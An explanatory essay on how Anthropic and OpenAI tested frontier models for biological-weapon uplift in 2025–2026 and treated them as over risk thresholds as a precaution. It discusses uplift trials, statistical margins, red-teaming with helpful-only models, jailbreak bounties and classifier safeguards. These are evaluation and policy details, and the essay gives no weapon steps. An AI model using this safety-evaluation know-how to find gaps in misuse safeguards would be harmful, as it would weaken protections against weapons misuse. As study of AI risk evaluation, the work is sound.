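# Precautionary findings in 2025 that frontier AI models may cross biological risk thresholds, and their weight as grounds for an international compute ceiling

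## Biological capability thresholds and what "could not rule out" means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In 2025 two of the companies that build them, Anthropic and OpenAI, released models for the first time under safeguards they had reserved for systems that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks on a virtual computer, and in August with the reasoning model inside GPT-5. Both companies described the step as a precaution, and neither announced that its model could give such help. These releases raise the question of whether a developer's doubt about its own model can justify a compute ceiling, an internationally agreed maximum for the training compute of any one model, which would also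 limit what every other developer may train.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The 2025 announcements, however, concerned the help that a finished model could give to a person with bad intentions, which developers judge by testing the model. The glossary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, describes FLOP as one indicator of a model's complexity and, "indirectly", of what it may be able to do. An argument for a compute ceiling based on the announcements therefore has to establish something about capability first, and how much it can establish depends on what the developers meant.

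### The two thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer fixes in advance, with a promise of stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. It helps to make the promise early because a company with a finished model, a launch date and rivals is badly placed to decide for the first time how much danger to accept, and because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic gave the second reason when it explained its decision on Claude Opus 4, saying that moving early let it develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them.

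Anthropic calls its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its 2025 policy words it in two slightly different ways. In the main text, CBRN-3 is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or STEM) to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". In the appendix, it is the ability to "significantly assist" people "with basic STEM backgrounds in obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. Because the appendix says "or deploying" where the main text says "and deploy", a model that helped someone obtain a pathogen but gave no further help would meet the appendix wording and arguably fall short of the main one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explains the new protections, uses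 the appendix version.

According to the appendix, Anthropic judges the model by comparing what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to it and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that the attackers have money, up to a year, and no specialist expertise at the start. The difference between the two outcomes is called uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with a model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. For example, a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift", meaning that people with limited scientific knowledge could use them to make dangerous weapons (Fortune, 2025).

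OpenAI calls its threshold High. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated that April, a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI shortens this definition in its system cards, the documents in which a developer reports the tests and safety decisions for a model it releases. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for example, the test is whether the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds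 of billions of dollars.

The two companies have much the same person in mind, someone with a general technical education and no specialist training. They use different baselines, but each is fixed at a past year. If a rival's model already on sale gives novices a great deal of help, a new model that gives exactly as much adds no danger, yet it exceeds both thresholds because the rival's model did not exist in either baseline year. Anthropic does this deliberately, explaining in a footnote that it measures against 2023 to see how much risk the current generations of models create. It concedes in the same footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

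Neither threshold is precise about how much help counts as "significant" or how many novices have to benefit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic admits it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of capabilities that would worry it, treats the list as sensitive, and plans to share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from knowing exactly where the threshold is. The developer itself may find it hard to show that a model is below a threshold it knows only roughly.

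A model that reaches CBRN-3 must have the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include safeguards against persistent attempts to misuse the model. They also include security for its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft by criminals, terrorists and most other attackers short of a state that targets the company specifically. A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs comparable safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, along with security controls. Both companies therefore usually respond when a model reaches a threshold by protecting that model better.

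Both companies' policies provide for pauses in development. If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 security in place for a model that required it, it would pause training of any model at least as capable until it had. OpenAI would halt development at a higher threshold, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. That threshold covers models that could help experts create novel threats and models that could make a biological threat without human help. Both companies also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would do so only under stated conditions, and Anthropic commits to pressing the US government for regulation in that case.

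### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling out a threshold means showing that a model is below it, and ruling it in means showing that the model is above it. Developers use this vocabulary too. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*, for example, has a heading that reads "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". The two terms don't cover every case, because the evidence may not show which side of the threshold a model is on.

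Suppose a developer asks its models 400 questions about why harmless laboratory experiments went wrong. Suppose also that, in earlier trials with volunteers, every model that scored under 40 per cent gave novices little or no help, and every model that scored over 80 per cent helped them a great deal. The developer can then rule out that a new model has crossed the threshold if it scores 20 per cent, and can conclude that it has if it scores 90 per cent. If the model scores 60 per cent, the developer can do neither, because some earlier models with that score helped novices and others did not.

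The range from 40 to 80 per cent reflects the developer's uncertainty about whether a model has crossed the threshold, not a moderate level of danger. A model at 60 per cent is already on one side of the threshold or the other, and a better test would show which.

Two companies could have identical evidence about the model at 60 per cent and still release it with different safeguards. A company that has promised to strengthen its safeguards once it has shown that a model is over the threshold would ship this one with ordinary protections. A second company that has promised to strengthen them unless it has shown that the model is under the threshold would ship it with strict ones. A newspaper reader who saw both releases would naturally conclude that the second company had built the more dangerous product.

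Anthropic, the second company, requires its staff to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below a capability threshold. If they cannot, Anthropic writes in its policy, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Under the same rule in the Claude Opus 4 announcement, the higher protections apply both to models that reach a threshold and to models that Anthropic has not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. Until October 2024, Anthropic relied instead on tests that it specified beforehand. It dropped them on the grounds that they could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted.

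To rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic's staff have to argue convincingly that they have mapped the likeliest and most serious ways someone could misuse it, and their tests must provide strong evidence that it lacks the necessary skills. They also have to try to draw out those skills with the resources a real attacker would have, and estimate informally how much further training and better techniques would raise the results before the next round of tests. To draw out the skills, they use a helpful-only model, a test version that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests. An ordinary model may decline to answer a question about pathogens that it could answer, and testers could mistake the refusal for ignorance. Refusals would not stop someone who had stolen the weights or found a way around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude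 Sonnet 4 reports that, as a further precaution for Opus 4, the testers evaluated several versions from different points in training and gave the decision-makers all their scores.

The model must also be below the threshold by a safety margin large enough that, barring surprising advances, it is unlikely to reach the threshold even as people learn to get more out of it. On the invented test, a careful developer might therefore refuse to vouch for any model scoring above 30 per cent, even though no model scoring under 40 has ever helped a novice. The developer would then put a model scoring 35 under strict protections, although it is harmless as far as anyone knows.

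OpenAI's written procedure is looser. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that the company chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached High. A committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results along with all other available evidence. It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold, determine that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI lists no option for a model that the committee cannot place. Treating ChatGPT agent as High anyway was consistent with the framework's general caution, but this part of the framework did not require it.

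The companies' statements also differ in what they report. Anthropic wrote that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", meaning it could not show that its model was below the threshold. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice to that degree, which alone is no sign of danger because the same would be true of a harmless system. The rest of OpenAI's case is that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, the new one was a little better, and enough small improvements will eventually carry a model over the threshold. This can fairly be read as an inability to rule the threshold out, but "could not rule out" is Anthropic's phrase, and OpenAI reached a similar position by extrapolating from a trend.

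One reason models end up in the middle, with a threshold neither ruled in nor ruled out, is that ruling it out is harder than ruling it in. A single well-run trial could rule a threshold in, if novices with the model managed a task that equally able novices without it could not. Ruling it out requires a claim about everything any attacker might get the model to do, including with techniques nobody has invented yet. OpenAI accordingly treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is excellent evidence that the model has reached a level but poor evidence that it has not.

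### When the tests weaken and the model stays the same

Suppose a model answers 35 per cent of the 400 questions correctly, and the developer has kept its cut-off at 40 per cent, without the extra margin. The questions are a sample of those the developer could have asked, so the score has a margin of error. For a share *p* of right answers out of *n* questions, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 400, this is 4.7 percentage points. The plausible range for the model is therefore 30.3 to 39.7 per cent. The top of that range is just below the cut-off, so the developer can narrowly rule the threshold out.

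Then 300 of the questions leak onto the internet. Future models may have been trained on the answers, so the developer discards those questions and retests the same model on the remaining 100. The score is still 35 per cent, but with *n* = 100 the margin is now 9.3 points. The plausible range therefore runs from 25.7 to 44.3 per cent, and its upper end is above the cut-off. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the developer must now treat the model as over the threshold and put it under strict protections, even though the model has not changed.

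Let *s* be the model's score and *L* the lowest score at which the developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The rule takes effect whenever *s* is at or above *L*. That can happen because *s* rose or because *L* fell, and the company will make the same public announcement in either case, that it could not rule out a crossing.

A fall in *L* sometimes reflects new evidence of danger. If a new trial showed that a model scoring 30 per cent had been helping novices after all, the developer would have to lower *L* because that model was more dangerous than it had thought. But the developer learns nothing about any model when *L* falls because questions have leaked. Tests also become less useful when scores are very high. Once every new model beats the specialists who wrote the questions, a high score no longer separates models that can guide a beginner through real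 work from models that are merely good at exams, and ruling danger in becomes as hard as ruling it out. Models that can browse may also look up an answer and score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, a problem OpenAI describes in connection with ChatGPT agent.

Such findings should therefore become more common as models improve, even if real danger develops slowly. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote to the rule in its policy, warning that there may be "a substantial period" in which models are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. When it activated the protections for Claude Opus 4, it also said that determining models' status takes longer as they approach a threshold.

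A developer with no trustworthy test would have *L* at zero and would have to put every model it examined under strict protections, however weak the model. Anthropic's policy partly limits this by requiring the full assessment only for a model that is notably more capable than the last one to undergo it. That means either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines raw FLOP with improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of better techniques for drawing abilities out of models. The officer in charge of the policy can also order an assessment. Anthropic therefore uses compute to help decide when to assess a model, and then uses the test results to decide which protections to apply.

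### Four misreadings

A precautionary finding is a developer's decision to treat a model as over a threshold because the developer could not rule out that the model had crossed it. People often interpret it as a stronger or weaker claim than this.

The most common mistake is to read a precautionary classification as a finding that the model crossed the threshold. On 18 July 2025, the day after ChatGPT agent was released, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, that a model with the High classification "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, who could then make known kinds of biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had written, in the introduction to the system card and on the short web page presenting it, that it would "treat this launch as High capability", that it had no definitive evidence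 of such help, and that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". The classification would imply that the model can help novices if OpenAI had found that the model met the definition of High, but OpenAI had only decided to act as though it did. After its second paragraph, the article does report that the approach was precautionary and that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence, and it quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that "we can't say for sure".

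Anthropic called the protections for Claude Opus 4 provisional and said that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold. It would have had no reason to say this if it had already found that the model was above the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the company's sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word three weeks later, this time for GPT-5's reasoning model.

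Even when a developer is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, it does not follow that the model *probably* has. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes the company as "not entirely certain" that Claude Opus 4 poses severe bioweapon risks and reports that it has not ruled the possibility out. This is accurate, and closer to Anthropic's meaning than the Fortune paragraph is to OpenAI's, but "not entirely certain" usually means nearly certain, and nothing in Anthropic's rule implies that. The rule does not mention a probability, so one developer might issue a precautionary finding when it puts the chance at one in fifty and another when it thinks the odds are even, and both could use the same words. Individual employees may well hold stronger views. Barak also said that "the risk is very real", and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that, on the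 company's modelling, it might be possible for someone to synthesise something like COVID. Kaplan's opinion was about what might be possible, and although both opinions are informed and deserve a hearing, they are separate from the finding.

Sceptics tend to make the opposite mistake and take the finding to mean that there is no evidence of danger. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High "even without definitive evidence of risk". Without the word "definitive", that phrase would be false, because both companies had some evidence of increased risk. Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some of the outside experts who tested it reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any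 model they had tested before. The best sign that the finding did not merely reflect tests that had stopped being informative is Anthropic's decision on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic assessed that model at the same time and under the same policy, determined that it had not improved enough to need ASL-3, and released it under the older protections, so the rule could still clear a model. Anthropic also ruled out the need for the next level of protections, ASL-4, for Claude Opus 4. The weapons threshold at that level, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with expert teams.

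A threshold concerns how much a model could help someone who sets out to mount an attack, not how likely an attack is. That likelihood also depends on how many people would try, and whether they could get hold of materials, do the laboratory work and avoid detection. Much of the testing behind the 2025 findings used helpful-only models, which the developers never released to the public. The released versions refuse many of the same requests and run under monitoring. OpenAI does link High capability to a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terrorism by non-state actors. However, the company expects that increase from a model that has crossed the threshold and lacks adequate safeguards, and the threshold doesn't specify the starting level of risk.

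## Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 protections, Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model would have the stronger ASL-3 protections, even if nobody had yet established that it needed them. Anthropic made this decision before it knew how that model, Claude Opus 4, would perform. The release of Opus 4 under ASL-3 is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do, because a less capable model might well have been released under ASL-3 too. The tests described in the system card are better evidence, as is Anthropic's judgement that they did not allow it to rule the threshold out.

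Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote the report. A second team criticised the report, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. Although CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, the tests Anthropic describes are all biological. Anthropic ran no chemical tests and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration and does not publish those results. It also withholds some cut-offs and scores as too sensitive, so outsiders can only partly check its reasoning.

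### The planning trial

CBRN-3 concerns what people can do with a model, and only one of the tests compared people who had a model with people who did not. Anthropic hired the participants through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor. It calls them novices but does not describe their training. They had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and did no laboratory work. Each group had 8 to 10 members. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed, along with extended reasoning and research tools. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

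The control group averaged 25% ± 13, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11 and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing each assisted score by the control score, which gave 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. (The published averages are rounded, so they give slightly different ratios.) Deloitte had updated its rubric since the previous round of testing, and Sonnet 3.7's uplift on the new version was 1.53×. Every participant's plan, including those written with Opus 4, had what Anthropic calls critical failures.

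Anthropic had worked out beforehand that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was slightly below 2.8×, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" to that threshold that it could not rule out ASL-3.

Whether that was reasonable depends on how precisely the trial measured the ratio. A standard approximation for the uncertainty in a ratio *R* of two averages works with its logarithm:

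SE(ln *R*) ≈ √((*s*₁/*m*₁)² + (*s*₀/*m*₀)²)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average scores of the assisted and control groups, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the standard errors of those averages. The 95 per cent range runs from *R* divided by *e* to the power 1.96 × SE to *R* multiplied by the same amount. Anthropic does not make clear what its ± signs mean. If ±13 is a standard deviation, which measures how much participants' scores varied, the standard error with nine people in a group is 13/√9, or 4.3 points. If it is half the width of a 95 per cent interval, the standard error is 13/1.96, or 6.6 points. It could also be the standard error itself.

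| Meaning of ± | Opus 4 (2.53×) | Sonnet 4 (1.70×) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

These ranges are rough because the groups were tiny and the approximation works best for large ones. But the Opus 4 range includes the acceptable limit of 2.8× whatever the ± means, so Anthropic was right that the trial could not show the model was below that limit. The range includes 5× only if ±13 is a standard error.

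About six-sevenths of the uncertainty in the Opus 4 ratio comes from the control group, who had no model. Their average score was low, so an error of a few points changes the ratio a great deal. If ±13 is a standard deviation and the true uplift is exactly 2.53×, Anthropic would have needed a much larger trial, with about 117 people in each group, to bring the top of the range below 2.8×.

### The cut-off that no model could reach

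In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a June analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that reaching the 5× line would have required a score of 125%, five times the control group's 25%. Anthropic does not give the range of possible scores, but if the maximum is 100%, a perfect plan from every participant would have produced an uplift of 4×.

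Anthropic gives an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, without defining it. Ho and Berg suggest that raw uplift may be the gain divided by the assisted score, which would make the cut-off equivalent to requiring an assisted score at least five times the control score. On this definition, Opus 4 scores (63 − 25)/63, or 0.60, and a group with perfect scores would get (100 − 25)/100, or 0.75. They think it would be more natural to define raw uplift as the assisted score minus the control score, which gives 0.38 for Opus 4 and again a maximum of 0.75. No model could have met this cut-off either, because both definitions require the control group to score 20% or less.

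The 5× cut-off may have made more sense under the earlier rubric, if unaided participants scored lower on it, but Anthropic does not discuss this. As it stood, the trial could clear a model or leave its status open, but it could not show that a model posed significant additional risk. The precautionary finding still holds because it depends on the 2.8× line, which a group could reach by scoring 70%. The Opus 4 group was seven points short of that score. But Opus 4's staying under 5× is not reassuring, because no model could have exceeded that cut-off, however dangerous it was.

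### The other tests

The remaining tests for ASL-3 examined the model on its own. Anthropic published numerical or pass-fail results for six of them:

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average expert score | Above | Above |
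| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA design and screening | Complete success for at least one pathogen | Not met | Not met |
| Laboratory biology questions (LAB-Bench) | Human level on all four parts | Three parts | Close on three parts |

The long virology tasks came closest to ruling in the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic built them with Deloitte, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science. The model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps to plan a workflow and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a virus, and it must get every subtask right. Under Anthropic's scheme, a score between 50% and 80% means that it needs further evidence, and a higher score rules in ASL-3. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, but Anthropic wrote only that the results increased its level of concern.

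There are some good reasons for this restraint. Opus 4 stayed in the middle zone on the other task, and most of its improvement over earlier models was in designing molecular sequences rather than writing laboratory protocols. The 83% is also a "max of 5" score, meaning the best of five attempts. On a separate test of creative biology, Anthropic argued that the average over many attempts was a more faithful measure than the best one, because an attacker could not tell which of the model's answers were correct. By the same reasoning, the score here should be an average, which would be lower than 83%. Using the best attempt is cautious when a developer is trying to rule out danger, but it makes a high score less convincing as evidence that the danger exists. Anthropic could have explained this in a sentence, but readers who compare the score with the cut-off have to work it out themselves.

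The virology questions with images gave Anthropic much less evidence. SecureBio wrote them to test whether someone can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and specialists answering within their own fields average only 22.1%. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten them, so Anthropic declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer usefully distinguish between models. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, because the best score then on record was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, which left plenty of room for improvement. They seem to be right about the test, since Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 slightly lower, so the questions could still rank models. But Anthropic's cut-off had stopped being informative, because all three models exceeded it.

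Opus 4 scored far below a numerical cut-off only on the knowledge questions. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic compared the model's answers with those that novices, people with relevant degrees and people with relevant doctorates had given in 2024. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, while the older Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 3.5 each beat them on 18. Anthropic considers the test's reliability low because people mark the answers by hand, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence against danger.

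In the DNA test, a model had to design fragments that would assemble properly and get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Every model could do one or the other, but none did both. Anthropic later found that it had shown the scores for two of the criteria incorrectly, and corrected them in August in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1. That model, a modest update to Opus 4, was still far from meeting either criterion reliably. On LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, Opus 4 matched or beat people at understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments. It was well below them at reading scientific figures, which kept it under the cut-off.

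Anthropic also asked biosecurity specialists at Deloitte to spend three days questioning the models, an exercise known as red-teaming. It set no numerical cut-off and asked for a written opinion on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase risk. The specialists reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They also found that both models still made critical errors, which would have caused many would-be attackers to fail.

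These mixed results support "could not rule out" better than any stronger or weaker statement. Opus 4 was clearly ahead of Sonnet 3.7 in the planning trial, the long virology tasks and the specialists' opinion, but no better on the knowledge questions. None of these tests had beginners do laboratory work, and Anthropic admits that it is unsure how uplift in such a test translates into real-world uplift. It estimates this with its own probabilistic model, which it has not published in the system card. Ho and Berg, who are outside Anthropic, reach a similar conclusion. They do not think that the tests used across the industry give strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they consider Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

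Anthropic was better able to rule out the next level, ASL-4, although its evidence was thinner than its confidence suggests. On the creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, Sonnet 4 0.37 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 0.41 ± 0.1. Anthropic calls this weak evidence, since nobody knows what score would indicate danger and SecureBio expects human experts to score only about 0.10. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below Anthropic's threshold for concern. Many answers to the other two were above it, but models could sometimes find the solution in the published literature instead of working it out, which inflated some scores. One bioengineering and biosecurity expert questioned Opus 4 for two days and found it about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7.

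### Why Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4

Anthropic released the smaller model, Sonnet 4, under ASL-2, although it scored above 50% on both long virology tasks, which put it in the range where Anthropic's scheme requires more evidence. Anthropic correctly wrote that Sonnet 4 remained below the "rule-in threshold", but the company's policy requires it to make the case that a model is far enough below that threshold, and a score of 63.5% does not do so. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic went further and said that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with the virology scores.

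The case for clearing Sonnet 4 rested mainly on its resemblance to Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared. In the planning trial, Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70× was close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53× and well under 2.8×. The Deloitte specialists found that it performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the virology questions with images.

This evidence is fairly good, with two weaknesses. First, it is unclear what the ± in the trial means. If it is a standard deviation, the plausible range for Sonnet 4's uplift ends at 2.5×, and the trial alone is enough to clear the model. If it is the half-width of a 95 per cent interval, the range ends at 3.0×, and the trial alone is not enough. Second, Anthropic gave participants an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it said was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further testing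 but did not expect to change its decision.

Comparing each model with the last one is also risky. A developer that clears every model for being only slightly better than its predecessor could eventually clear one that has crossed an important threshold. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing the creative biology test, and therefore declined to treat a score near Sonnet 3.7's as strong evidence that a model was safe on that test. The same caution applies to Sonnet 4.

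### What ASL-3 changed

Anthropic added classifiers to Opus 4. These are separate AI models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow class of harmful biological information in real time. When Anthropic repeated its biology-related test requests with the classifiers running, they blocked every harmful response. Anthropic also began monitoring conversations after the fact, paid outside researchers to report "universal jailbreaks" (prompting strategies that reliably defeat the safeguards) and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. To protect the weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, those limits give the company time to notice a theft. These measures were provisional, and none limited how much computation Anthropic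 could use to train its next model.

### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic appears never to have settled whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. In August 2025 it released Opus 4.1 under ASL-3, again as a precaution. It judged the improvement over Opus 4 too small to require a full assessment and ran only automated tests. Anthropic reported scores of 86% and 67% on the long virology tasks, one slightly higher than Opus 4's and the other slightly lower. These tests did not measure how much help people would get from the model.

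A month later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) restated the finding and added that participants in the planning trial who used the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with AI models and plans written with the internet alone, so Anthropic described its own results as "clearer warning signs". In a footnote, it acknowledged that the size of the risk was still debated inside the company.

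In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the new version gives it less reason to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first it published under the new policy, Anthropic explains that it must still address this question but now puts more weight on the overall risk after accounting for its protections, which it assesses in regular Risk Reports. If the protections are already in place, it may say less about the threshold, because less depends on the answer. It now uses the term ASL only for sets of protections.

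This is a sensible way to choose safeguards. A company that has already adopted strict protections gains little by spending months proving that it needed them. But people outside the company may have other reasons to want to know whether the protections were needed, and under the new policy they are less likely to find out.

The new policy also replaced the old weapons thresholds. CB-1 closely follows the main wording of CBRN-3, but leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and covers only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers significant help to more capable attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, in making weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic concedes that, read literally, CB-2 would already cover many models, since they make such teams more productive in general. It therefore interprets the threshold as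 requiring a much larger change, like giving the team continuous access to a world-leading expert.

Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1, but still gave Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the general public, protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its tests were consistent with the model providing specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. In a trial that involved writing a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus already described in the scientific literature, participants did better with Mythos Preview than with earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the model did not pass CB-2, because experts found that it proposed overcomplicated experiments and was poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones.

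Two wiki pages, both titled *Claude Mythos Preview*, give second-hand figures for the protocol trial. The first reports that participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.5 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 with the internet alone. The second also gives 4.3 for Mythos Preview, but 6.6 for Opus 4.6. If the figures are right, participants using Mythos Preview still made several serious mistakes on average, but fewer than half as many as those with the internet alone. These counts cannot be compared directly with the 2.53× for Opus 4, which came from a different task and scoring method. The second page also lists CB-1 as "likely crossed", which is stronger than anything in Anthropic's own statement about the threshold.

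Anthropic's language became firmer in June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to everyone else. In their system card, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model does not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) goes further in its summary of Fable 5 in the Transparency Hub, a public collection of short reports on its models. It writes that Mythos 5's capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves", but does not name the thresholds.

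Anthropic has not stayed that firm. In the same month it wrote of the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, "We think it is capable of significantly helping" people with basic technical backgrounds to produce known weapons. It published no such statement of belief with Opus 4. In July, however, it wrote of the stronger Claude Opus 5 that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the threshold. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic thinks its models probably pass but is not certain. But if it cannot say with full confidence that any model passes, that includes Opus 4.

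Anthropic gave a different kind of reason when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It said the model was broadly as capable as previous models that it had "conservatively treated" as able to give such help, so it treated Opus 5.5 the same way. This is a sound way to choose protections, but it adds little evidence about the threshold because the earlier classifications were themselves partly precautionary. Any new evidence has to come from testing each model.

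Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 does not cross CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 earlier that month. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on LessWrong, agrees with that earlier conclusion based on the public evidence, but objects that the judgement depended heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts.

By October 2026 Anthropic was applying the CB-1 classification to models well below its most capable ones. It treated Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model built for speed, as meeting CB-1 based only on automated tests, without a trial of people using it or questioning by experts.

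## OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI argued from a trend, whereas Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 4 against cut-offs it set in advance. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI acknowledged that each recent gain "may appear minor" by itself, but reasoned that its models were already close to the High threshold and that such gains together could carry them over it.

Anthropic published many of its cut-offs, so outsiders could partly check its argument. OpenAI's argument depends on how close the earlier models were to the High threshold, and OpenAI gave no measure of this. It compared the agent with human experts on several tests but did not say what score would mean that a novice could make a weapon. It also did not report anything like Anthropic's planning trial.

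### OpenAI's own tests of the agent

OpenAI had human scores to compare with the agent's on three written tests. The first used 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio about virology lab procedures that had gone wrong. The helpful-only agent, with web browsing on, scored no higher than earlier models. Both the agent and the earlier models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%, so the result is no reason to single out the agent.

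For the second test, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse and made them harder by removing the answer options. Each question describes a published laboratory protocol with a serious error, gives the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI also gave the questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The agent scored higher than any other model OpenAI compared, but below both the experts' median score (42%) and their consensus score (54%).

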